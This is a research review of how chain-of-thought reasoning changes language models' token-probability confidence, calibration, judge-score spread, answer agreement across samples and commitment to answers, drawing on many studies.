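| | All questions, direct | All questions, with a chain | Same answer, direct | Same answer, with a chain |
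|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, the error grew in five of the seven models and shrank in the two OpenAI models. On the questions with the same answer, it grew in all seven.

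The second result matters because it compares confidence at equal accuracy. If a model gives the same answer to a question under both prompts, it is either right both times or wrong both times. Suppose this happens on 100 questions and 80 of the answers are right. Accuracy is then 80% under both prompts. If average confidence rises from 0.86 to 0.97, overconfidence grows from 6 to 17 percentage points, and better answers can't explain the increase.

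This also explains why GPT-4o's calibration seemed to improve. Over all questions, reasoning corrected some of its wrong answers, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. Without those corrections, its calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.09.

Confidence after a chain matched accuracy on these questions less well than confidence without one. Reaching an answer again by reasoning could justify more confidence in it, because such answers are probably right more often. The error for direct answering is lower on these questions than on the full test in every model, which fits this. But the accuracy on these questions already includes that advantage, so it doesn't explain the poorer match.

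The effect is 0.15 for the two Llama models but only 0.02 for Gemma and the OpenAI models. Fu and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, which depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Over all questions, it improved for three models, including GPT-4o, where it fell from 0.28 to 0.22. So for some models, the probability after a chain is a better forecast overall, even though the chain has inflated it.

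Confidence rose in nearly every subject, and most of the largest gains were in the sciences. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably.

Two of their examples show that the final probability can depend only loosely on the quality of the reasoning. One question was which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model's chain wrongly listed all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), but the model then chose bradycardia, which happens to be correct. Its probability was about 10 percentage points higher than when the model chose it without a chain. In the other example, a coherent but mistaken chain about two moral scenarios led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%. Fu and colleagues point out that correct chains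 usually ended above 99%, so the probability was still somewhat informative, but a user who treated 94% as the chance of being right would be badly misled.

They suggest that the rise comes from the way models generate text, since a chain of reasoning in favor of option c makes "c" the likely next token. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, the study of vision-language models, wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities when they appeared more often in the chain, which fits this account.

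A reasoning model trained to forecast world events showed a similar pattern. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, inserted an empty reasoning section to make the model answer at once. They compared the probability of its top answer with and without its own chain, at the same position in the output. The chain raised this probability on 67% of 302 questions. Where the immediate answer was wrong, the chain corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

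Confidence did not rise on the remaining third of the questions, so the effect is only a tendency. Because the result comes from a reasoning model, it is also only indirect evidence about prompting. The model's stated numerical confidence hardly changed, so an answer can become more probable without a matching rise in stated confidence.

The change in token probabilities can affect tools that rely on them. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Chain-of-thought prompting made hallucinations less frequent but tended to make the detection methods less effective.

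### Models that score other models' text

When a question has one right answer, a model loses nothing by becoming surer of it. But when a model grades writing, its uncertainty between a 7 and an 8 can be useful. Developers often use language models to judge other models' responses, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines how reasoning affects the scores these judges give.

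In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response at a time and scores it from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it sees two responses together and scores both. Wang, Zhang and Choi read the probability of every possible score and used these probabilities to find the mode and the mean. The mode is the most probable score, which greedy decoding would return. The mean is the average of all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. They then checked whether people preferred the response with the higher score, counting a tie as half a point. Their main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

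When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before giving a pointwise score on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with the scale compressed to run from 0 to 1. On the original nine-point scale, that is a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The standard deviation also fell in every other setting measured for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

Using the mean, the judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, both kinds of scoring, and five sets of questions (four RewardBench categories and the MT-Bench benchmark).

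A small example shows why reasoning hurts the mean more than the mode. Suppose a judge gives response A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives response B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. Comparing modes gives a tie because both are 7, while comparing means favors A, 7.4 to 6.6. If the judge reasons first and ends up giving both responses a 7 with probability 0.98, comparing modes still gives a tie. The means can now differ only through the remaining 0.02, so they lose almost all of the judge's slight preference for A.

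In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean chose the better response 72% of the time. A tie earns half a point, so using the mean instead of the mode should raise accuracy by about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. The actual difference was 4.0. With reasoning, the mean was right on only 64% of the tied pairs.

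The loss of spread alone does not predict the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o's pointwise scores lost more than half their spread, but its accuracy on RewardBench with the mean was 87.4% with reasoning and 88.0% without. On MT-Bench, it was slightly more accurate with reasoning. The large losses of accuracy were in the smaller judges. Llama 3.1 8B's spread fell less in proportion, but it scored 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. Some of its lost accuracy could therefore come from poor explanations. The study also used only one reasoning prompt for each type of judgment.

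In pairwise ranking, however, where the judge only names the better of two responses, reasoning mostly improved accuracy. All three smaller judges were more accurate with reasoning on both MT-Bench and RewardBench, while GPT-4o was more accurate with it only on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two texts is harder for a small model than scoring one, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information about uncertainty. There is also less of that information to lose, because with only two options the mean and the mode of a single judgment give the same winner, and the exact probabilities matter only when one combines several judgments.

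The most extreme result was for Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging. On MT-Bench, its ranking accuracy was 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. Random choice would give 50%, so the prompt without reasoning seems to have failed outright, and the gap is weak evidence about spread. When the same model scored both responses directly instead of ranking them, its accuracy was 80.9%.

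### One chain compared with all chains

None of these results shows that different chains would lead to the same answer. When a model answers directly with a single token, the token probabilities are its full answer distribution, but the probabilities after a chain are conditional on that chain. Comparing the two therefore leaves out the disagreement between chains, which is the other term in the entropy identity.

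Most of these studies, including those by Yang and colleagues and by Wang, Zhang and Choi, also decoded the chain greedily, so each question had one fixed chain. Wang, Zhang and Choi read the scores after a single explanation for each prompt, and they state that they did not combine many runs with reasoning. Their work therefore doesn't establish that reasoning narrows a judge's scores overall. They attribute the lost spread to the model committing to one version of its reasoning, and sampling more versions might restore some of it.

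One can estimate how much disagreement between chains would be needed to restore all of it. For a given response, the total variance of the score is the average variance after a chain plus the variance of the mean scores from different chains. After GPT-4o's explanation, the standard deviation was about 0.31 points on the nine-point scale, compared with 0.82 without one. The total would be equal to the direct spread if the mean scores from different chains had a standard deviation of

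$$\sqrt{0.82^2 - 0.31^2} \approx 0.76 \text{ points}$$

This figure is rough because it treats averages over many responses as if they described one typical response. But a difference of about three-quarters of a point between chains is plausible. If the chains differed by more than that, reasoning would have widened the overall distribution of answers while narrowing the distribution after each chain.

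The ranking experiment shows that a model can be nearly certain at the end of each chain and still contradict itself between chains. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position, so Wang, Zhang and Choi ran each pair twice, with the order swapped, and measured how far apart the two judgments were on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average difference was almost the same with reasoning (0.086) as without it (0.087), but the average squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but shrinks everything between them, so the two averages with reasoning can be this close only if nearly all the disagreement came from complete or nearly complete reversals. On roughly one pair in twelve, GPT-4o ended one chain almost certain that one response was better and ended the other almost certain of the opposite.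 The two chains are not repeated samples of one question, however, because the prompts presented the responses in different orders.

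## Agreement among answers from many chains

Researchers sampling each question many times have found that reasoning can raise agreement among the answers, lower it or leave it about the same. Agreement rises most where reasoning makes a model much more accurate. In one pair of models, reasoning also made the wrong answers more alike. This greater similarity explains only a small part of the estimated rise in agreement on mathematics problems, but perhaps half of it on multiple-choice questions.

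### The same model with thinking on and off

The theory section used Althoubi's error collision rate $C$. Althoubi measured it in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, open models with a trained thinking mode that the user can switch off. The weights, questions and sampling settings were the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the switch. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6.

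Three of the five benchmarks contain open-ended mathematics problems: MATH-500, 90 problems from AIME, and 83 from AMC, the last two being American competitions. The other two benchmarks are multiple choice. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the MMLU-Pro sample has 300 questions with ten options each. Althoubi calculated $C$ for each question with at least two wrong answers and averaged the results.

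| Error collision rate | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The rate rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about once in a thousand times. They aren't fully independent, because two closely related models answered the same questions. Six of the ten differences have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero.

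The averages in each row also cover different questions, because thinking made the models more accurate. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 questions with thinking off and to only 25 with it on. Those 25 are presumably harder, and models may repeat the same mistake more often on hard questions in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions with at least two wrong answers in both modes. The collision rate rose in all nine usable comparisons, by a median of 0.124; the tenth had only seven such questions, too few to use. Only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, all on multiple-choice questions. For mathematics, the evidence is mainly that the rate rose in every usable comparison.

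Accuracy on each question can still differ when the questions are matched. As the theory section explained, $C$ also rises when a model makes fewer scattered errors but gives its most common wrong answer exactly as often as before. The matched results therefore show that the remaining errors are more alike, but not that chain of thought leads more samples to a wrong answer.

Althoubi also counted distinct answers from the 8B model on MATH-500, finding 522 with thinking off and 339 with it on. Counting separately for each question would give at least about 500, so Althoubi seems to have counted each value once across the whole benchmark. The totals must also include correct answers, because the model gave only about 150 wrong answers in 4,000 samples with thinking on, compared with about 590 with it off. Higher accuracy alone would lower such a count, since correcting an error often removes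 a value from the list. The drop in distinct answers is therefore much weaker evidence of concentration than the collision rate.

### How much of the agreement comes from accuracy

The effect of the rise in $C$ can be estimated from the probability that two samples match, $a^2 + (1-a)^2C$. This requires the accuracy $a$ on each question, but Althoubi reports averages over each benchmark. Two opposite assumptions give a rough range. The model could be equally accurate on every question, or it could always get some questions right and always get the rest wrong. In the second case, the average match probability is $a + (1-a)C$.

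The table gives results under both assumptions for the 8B model on two benchmarks, leaving out samples without a usable answer. The gain from accuracy is the increase with $C$ held at its thinking-off value, and the rest comes from the change in $C$.

| | Match probability, off | Match probability, on | Gain from accuracy | Gain from $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, equal accuracy | 41.5% | 50.2% | 7.0 points | 1.7 points |
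| GPQA-Diamond, always right or always wrong | 82.8% | 91.5% | 4.2 points | 4.5 points |
| AIME, equal accuracy | 13.1% | 62.6% | 48.8 points | 0.6 points |
| AIME, always right or always wrong | 31.9% | 84.0% | 49.5 points | 2.6 points |

On AIME, the model's accuracy rose from 21% to 78%, which accounts for almost all of the increase in agreement under either assumption. Agreement increased much less on GPQA-Diamond, and more concentrated errors could account for as much as half of that increase. Under the second assumption, $C$ contributes less than a tenth of the increase on each mathematics benchmark and about half on each multiple-choice benchmark.

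The same figures give the probability that two samples share a wrong answer, which is $(1-a)^2C$ on each question. On GPQA-Diamond it fell from 16% to 11% under the first assumption and from 32% to 29% under the second. It also fell in the other nine comparisons. Wrong answers became more alike, but they also became rarer, and the second change was larger. (This conclusion could fail if thinking made accuracy much more uneven across questions, which the averages can't rule out.)

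The larger problem for the claim about prompts is that Qwen3 still writes out its reasoning when its thinking mode is off. The 8B model averaged about 1,700 tokens per question with thinking mode off and about 7,100 with it on. The 32B model averaged about 1,100 and 5,600. The experiment therefore compares short chains with long ones, and could miss any narrowing that happens between no chain and a short one.

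Althoubi also compared models from different families. On MATH-500, collision rates ranged from 0.48 to 0.71 in four models that used thinking and from 0.30 to 0.44 in four that did not. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the two groups' rates overlapped. Gemma 3 27B, which has no thinking mode, had a higher collision rate on GPQA-Diamond than two Olmo 3 reasoning models. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of thinking from other differences between the families.

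*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also tested Qwen3, using six models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets. With long reasoning, the models answered more consistently when a question was reworded, although many answers still changed. Accuracy improved too, which may explain the greater consistency here as well.

### A thinking mode that lowered agreement

With medical images, a trained thinking mode had the opposite effect. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL on 1,192 yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. The models answered each question three times with thinking on and three times with it off, at a temperature of 0.8. The prompt told them to reply with only "yes" or "no", so they had little room to reason with thinking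 off.

Gemini's three answers were identical 87.1% of the time with thinking off and 78.3% with it on. For Seed1.5-VL, the figures were 92.5% and 91.7%. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.1% to 72.9% for Gemini and from 75.9% to 76.0% for Seed1.5-VL.

These results are easier to interpret than most because $C$ is always 1 on yes-or-no questions. If the three runs are independent, the probability that they all match on a question is

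$$a^3 + (1-a)^3 = 1 - 3a(1-a)$$

Consistency on a question is 1 when the model is always right or always wrong, and 1/4 when it is right half the time. Gemini's lower consistency therefore means that thinking moved its accuracy on some questions towards one half, while leaving the average almost unchanged. If its accuracy on every question were either 0, one half or 1, the share of questions at one half would have risen from 17% to 29%.

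The extra consistency with thinking off was a poor sign of correctness. Average accuracy was nearly the same in both modes, so thinking must have disrupted about as many consistently wrong answers as consistently right ones. A user who saw only the consistency figures might prefer the direct answers, though they were no more accurate.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Li and colleagues' claim was about prompts, and the closest test of it with repeated sampling found almost no change in agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from language models. Seventeen of them compared a plain prompt with one that asked for a chain of thought, using GPT-4.1-mini. They drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, and each participant used both prompts on the same questions. Together they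 covered 180 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 172 from AIME.

On GPQA-Diamond, average agreement was 0.80 with the plain prompt and 0.79 with the chain-of-thought prompt. Agreement was at least 0.8 in 59% of the results with either prompt. On AIME, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.61. Yet the share of right answers rose by about seven percentage points on both benchmarks.

Accuracy can rise without a rise in agreement if the samples move from a common wrong answer to an equally common right one. Ding found something like this in the majority answers. When a prompt changed whether the majority answer was right, the change was from wrong to right two to five times more often than the reverse.

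The small rise on AIME is hard to tell from no change. Two other groups in the course also ran GPT-4.1-mini with plain prompts, and the three groups' average agreement on AIME was 0.46, 0.51 and 0.58. Comparing prompts within each participant removes much of this variation, but the participants also wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of the model they used. Given these results, a large and general narrowing effect is unlikely for this model, but a small one remains possible.

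*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual recall, found that a chain-of-thought prompt could even make right answers less repeatable. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, with and without reasoning. The Gemini and GPT-5 models used their trained thinking modes, while Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 received a chain-of-thought prompt.

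Calderon and colleagues estimated how many questions a model would get right at least a given share of the time. A low threshold, such as one right answer in eight, tests whether the model can find the answer at all, while a threshold of seven in eight tests whether it does so reliably. Reasoning improved results at low thresholds in all the models they plotted. At high thresholds, it helped the models trained to think and gave GPT-4.1 a modest gain, but it made the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 worse.

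So the prompt helped Gemma 3 recall some facts it usually missed, but made it less reliable on others it usually got right. Calderon and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly made its responses more varied, which is a reasonable interpretation, but their measure counts right answers rather than matching ones. A model would score zero on a question whether it gave the same wrong answer eight times or eight different wrong answers. The results show that Gemma 3 gave the right answer nearly every time on fewer questions, but not whether its wrong answers also became more varied.

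In *Think Again!* (2025), prompts that asked for reasoning or self-reflection also made models less consistent on questions of opinion than direct prompts did. Models answered each question five times, and the researchers measured how far apart the answers were on a scale. The paper suggests that reasoning may bring out conflicting considerations, or that different chains may lead to different views, but it doesn't test these explanations separately. Because opinion questions have no right answer, greater accuracy can't make the samples more alike and so hide any spread that the chains introduce.

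*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) describes a method, BSDetector, that uses a chain-of-thought prompt partly to obtain more varied samples. The paper predates Li and colleagues' claim that chains remove variety. BSDetector first takes an answer at temperature 0 from the user's own prompt. It then samples five more answers with a prompt that asks for step-by-step analysis, and measures how well they match the original. It combines this measure with the model's own judgment of the answer to produce a confidence score.

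Chen and Mueller tested the method with and without the chain-of-thought prompt and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On GSM8K, AUROC was 0.951 with the prompt and 0.837 without it. The prompt also helped on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems (0.927 against 0.882), on commonsense questions (0.769 against 0.665) and slightly on trivia (0.817 against 0.792).

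They attributed the improvement to greater diversity, but they did not count how many different answers each prompt produced. More accurate samples could also have caused it. Five correct reasoned samples will contradict a wrong original answer and lower its score, even if all five are identical. This could well have happened often on GSM8K, where the benefit was largest and the original answers were right only 47% of the time. The ablation shows that reasoned samples were useful for checking a direct answer, but it is not evidence that they varied more among themselves.

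### Training, tasks and temperature

The results may be mixed because trained reasoning narrows answers while prompted reasoning does not. The factual-recall study fits this explanation, since reliability improved in the models with trained thinking and fell in Gemma 3. But those models also differ in size and training data, and Calderon and colleagues note that they can't separate these influences. Two results also don't fit such a simple division. Gemini became less consistent with a trained mode in the radiology study, and GPT-4.1 gained modestly from a prompt.

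The kind of task seems to matter at least as much. Many routes through an arithmetic problem lead to the same answer, and writing out the calculation may remove a mistake the model would otherwise make. Reasoning helps less when the model can't make out a detail in a scan, and the model may argue for "yes" in one chain and "no" in another. In Althoubi's data, the largest estimated rise in agreement was on AIME, where thinking raised accuracy most. Agreement fell on the yes-or-no radiology questions, where accuracy hardly changed, and on opinion questions, which have no correct answer.

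The division between calculation and facts doesn't explain every result. Althoubi found more concentrated errors on both mathematics and knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, and trained thinking made factual recall more repeatable in Gemini and GPT-5. How much a chain helps a particular model answer a question probably predicts agreement better than the question's subject does. But Ding's results show that accuracy can improve by several points while agreement stays the same.

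Temperature may contribute to the loss of consistency because a longer text contains more random draws. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing the final answer, the answer would change about 0.5% of the time with five tokens and about 32% of the time with 380. On the radiology questions, Gemini generated an average of 381 thinking tokens and its consistency fell by nearly nine percentage points, while Seed1.5-VL generated an average of 75 and its consistency fell by less than one point. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and these two differ in many other ways.

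This calculation also assumes that a model never recovers from an unlucky draw, but a long chain can include checks that correct an earlier mistake. The thinking chains that Althoubi sampled were thousands of tokens long, and their answers still appear to have agreed more than those from shorter chains. Althoubi used a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.8 in the radiology study and 1 in the experiments on GPT-4.1-mini and factual recall. The lower temperature could have made the chains vary less, but the studies also used different tasks and models. Separating these effects would require sampling the same questions with and without chains at several temperatures.

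### Answer options and the order they come in

On multiple-choice questions, sampled answers can agree for reasons that have little to do with the content of the options. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA-Diamond questions by changing the order of the options. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer was right on 50% of the questions in the original order and 29% after shuffling, though the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few questions. Its majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of questions. The model also chose option D about 16% of the time, whatever that option contained.

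Some of the high agreement under the plain prompt could therefore reflect a preference for a position in the list of options. A chain of thought might replace that preference with agreement about the content, so accuracy improves while average agreement stays about the same. This would fit the results on GPQA-Diamond, but testing it would require shuffling the options under both prompts.

Althoubi argues that the position of the options can't explain the rise in the collision rate on multiple-choice questions, because the weights and questions are the same in both modes. That rules out a positional preference of fixed strength, but not one that varies with the text before the answer, including the chain. The higher collision rates on open-ended mathematics are better evidence against a purely positional explanation, since those questions have no options.

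### Baseline answers that contain reasoning

A comparison between reasoning and direct answering also depends on whether the model actually answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct answers. They then told 29 open models to give only the final answer. On average, 43% of the answers on GSM8K were longer than 16 tokens. A language model judged a sample of these long answers and found a reasoning step in 63% of the sample.

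Ariel and colleagues obtained answers without reasoning, which they call forced answers, by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens. On the MATH-500 questions where models had replied at length despite being told to answer directly, those replies were right 38.0% of the time, forced answers 17.7%, and answers after a chain-of-thought prompt 46.9%. The supposedly direct answers therefore already had much of the benefit of reasoning.

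In one test, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions even with its reasoning mode off. A chain-of-thought prompt improved its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over telling it to show no working, but by 16.0 points over forced answers.

This problem may affect the comparison on GPT-4.1-mini. With plain prompts, the model's majority answer was right on 36% of the AIME questions, which seems very unlikely for competition mathematics if it wrote no working. If many of the plain-prompt samples contained a chain of thought, the two sets of answers would look alike even if reasoning changes agreement.

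Unrequested reasoning can also make the narrowing look larger than it is. Suppose a model always answers 40 when it writes no steps and always answers 25 when it does. If it reasons unasked in half of its baseline samples, the baseline answers split evenly between 40 and 25, so the first-second distance is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. With a chain-of-thought prompt, every answer is 25, so the distance is 1 and the entropy is 0. The prompt appears to have narrowed the answers, but samples with no reasoning would all have been 40, giving the same distance and entropy as the prompted samples.

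A baseline that mixes direct and reasoned answers can be more varied than either kind alone. This could have contributed to Li and colleagues' observation if their models sometimes wrote out steps without being asked. Ariel and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, so their accuracy results can't show how often this happens.

The experiments suggest two ways to get a cleaner baseline for repeated sampling. One is to force the answer. The other is to put five example questions before the real one, with answers but no reasoning. On GSM8K, this second method cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%.

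## Experiments that alter the chain: calculation or commitment

A chain can make an answer more probable because its steps work the answer out, or because the final tokens repeat a conclusion already stated in the text. Researchers who cut, extended or masked chains have found evidence of both. On easy multiple-choice questions, the model would often have given the same answer before its first step, but on mathematics problems and hard science questions, the answer usually changes as the chain proceeds. In either case, the probability of the final answer depends heavily on the conclusion already in the chain, and is a poor guide to whether that conclusion is right.

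### What would separate the two explanations

If the steps help the model calculate the answer, its confidence should rise more for right answers than for wrong ones. Its confidence should also depend on the content of the steps and fall when an experimenter damages them. If the chain only commits the model to an answer, confidence should rise equally for right and wrong answers, and damaging the steps should have little effect as long as the conclusion is unchanged.

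A rise in confidence alone can't show whether the model calculated its answer or committed to one early. Every chain could end near certainty if the model actually calculated but made a mistake half the time, and also if it picked a number at random and then justified it.

Some rise is in fact unavoidable. Let $q(a)$ be the probability of an answer when the model answers directly. If the model samples its chain and answer at a temperature of 1, the average gain in the log-probability of the answer it ends with is

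$$\sum_r p(r \mid x) \sum_a p(a \mid x, r)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid x, r)}{q(a)}$$

The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. So the answer a chain arrives at must, on average, be at least as probable after the chain as before it, whatever the steps contain.

An equal rise in probability for right and wrong answers is more informative, but the model may still be calculating, since calculations can be faulty. The equal rise shows that the probability does not indicate whether an answer is correct. Damaging the chain is a more direct test, provided that the damage affects the working, because deleting only the stated conclusion would lower confidence under either explanation.

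### Masking the answer inside the chain

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith tested four open vision-language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The questions came from four benchmarks. OK-VQA requires general knowledge about what a picture shows, MathVista tests visual mathematics, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions. The fourth, Oxford-IIIT Pet, asks for the breed of a cat or dog and served as a control because reasoning helps little with that task.

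One of their measures of confidence multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They tested whether it separates right answers from wrong ones using the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how fast the error rate falls as answers are discarded, starting with the least confident. The ratio is 1 if all the wrong answers are discarded first and 0 if the order is no better than random.

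With the chain-of-thought prompt, this ratio fell in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, it fell from 0.432 to 0.219, although accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4%. The calibration error of the same probability grew in 13 of the 16 combinations. For a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason, the ratio on MathVista was 0.011, barely better than discarding answers at random.

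Welch and colleagues then sorted the questions by whether the chain had corrected the answer, made it wrong, left it right, or left it wrong. Answer-token confidence tended to rise in all four groups, but agreement among ten sampled answers and the model's yes-or-no judgment of its own answer did not rise systematically.

They also followed Qwen3-VL-8B through its chains on MathVista and calculated, at each point, the probability of the answer the chain would eventually give. That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong. Because this method compares the same answer before and after the chain, it avoids a weakness of Fu and colleagues' comparison, in which the wrong answers came from different questions.

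The proposed explanation is "implicit answer conditioning": as the chain converges on a conclusion, its text makes the answer tokens predictable before the model reaches them. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the chain converged on 3. The probability of "3 inches" rose along the way and ended higher than when the model gave the same wrong answer directly. Token probability therefore can't be used to tell whether an answer is true or only follows from the text before it.

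Length does not explain the rise in confidence. Among equally correct answers, longer chains went with lower confidence. This counts against the idea that any extra text raises confidence, but it doesn't show that lengthening a particular chain would lower it, because harder questions probably call for longer chains.

Confidence was higher when the answer appeared more times in the chain, in all the models and datasets and among wrong answers alone. Repetition might not cause the higher confidence, because a model could repeat an answer more often when the question is easy for it. To test for a causal effect, Welch and colleagues took chains by Qwen3-VL-8B that contained the final answer, replaced every exact occurrence with a placeholder, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the prediction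 rejection ratio.

| | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On the 3,900 OK-VQA cases, masking the answer recovered 94% of the ranking quality lost to the chain, while random masking recovered 19%. The answers never changed, so accuracy can't explain the improvement. This is strong evidence that, on these short general-knowledge questions, repeated mentions of the answer made its probability a less reliable sign of correctness.

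On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only 21% of the loss, and random masking made the ranking worse than the intact chain did. The random masks fell mostly on the working, so this is the closest the study comes to testing damaged steps. The result suggests that the working in a mathematical chain carries some information about whether the answer is right, as the calculation account predicts. However, the placeholders could also have caused part of the damage, since models are rarely given text with gaps in it.

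In mathematics, masking the answer can also erase part of the calculation. If the answer is 5, the procedure also removes a 5 from an intermediate step such as 5 × 3. The no-chain figures are not an exact target either, because they come from ranking a different set of answers. On these MathVista questions, accuracy was 62.9% without a chain and 72.9% with one.

Even the OK-VQA result doesn't rule out that the chain helped the model work out the answer. A sound calculation also ends by stating its result, which the model then copies into the answer. Masking shows that the final probability depends on this copying, but not how the answer got into the chain. Masking also can't remove a conclusion that the text implies without naming. The experiment keeps each answer fixed, so it can't show whether other chains would have reached the same answer.

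### Rewriting the last quarter of a chain

Another way to test whether a chain has committed the model to an answer is to discard the chain's ending and generate a new one. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, did this with five reasoning models on a set of science olympiad problems and on problems from three mathematics competitions. They cut each output after 75% of its tokens, let the model continue from there, and checked whether it reached the same answer again.

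Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all twenty combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows two of the benchmarks and includes only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

| | Science, right answers | Science, wrong answers | AIME 2025, right answers | AIME 2025, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 22% | 96% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 14% | 88% | 43% |
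| Nemotron3-30B | 51% | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45% | 38% | 70% | 43% |
| Ministral3-14B | 56% | 26% | 77% | 26% |

If every chain's answer were already fixed at the three-quarter mark, all these figures would be near 100%. On the science problems, most wrong answers disappeared when the model wrote a new ending, so those answers were not yet fixed. On AIME, GPT-OSS-120B returned to the same wrong answer 62% of the time, which looks more like commitment. Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may come from consistent miscalculations and scientific ones from patchier knowledge, but they did not test this.

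The gap between how often right and wrong answers recur is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could appear even if the first three-quarters of the chain had no influence. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and scatters its errors over many values. An entirely new chain would then repeat a right answer 60% of the time and any particular wrong answer hardly ever. The gap persisted on problems that the models solved less than half the time, but scattered errors could produce it there too. Comparing how often each answer recurs with how often it appears among fresh chains would isolate the effect of the text already written.

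For voting, the gap is useful whatever its cause. In the proposed method, an answer that comes back counts as a full vote. If the new ending gives a different answer, both answers get a reduced vote, which is one eighth in the most aggressive version. With only two possible answers, these reduced votes cancel out. If $\pi$ is the model's accuracy and $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the recurrence rates of right and wrong answers, then with enough samples the right answer wins when

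$$\pi\, r_C > (1-\pi)\, r_W$$

An ordinary vote needs $\pi$ to exceed 50%. With recurrence rates of 66% and 22%, the weighted vote needs $\pi$ to exceed only about 25%. Real problems have more than two possible answers, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the method's accuracy.

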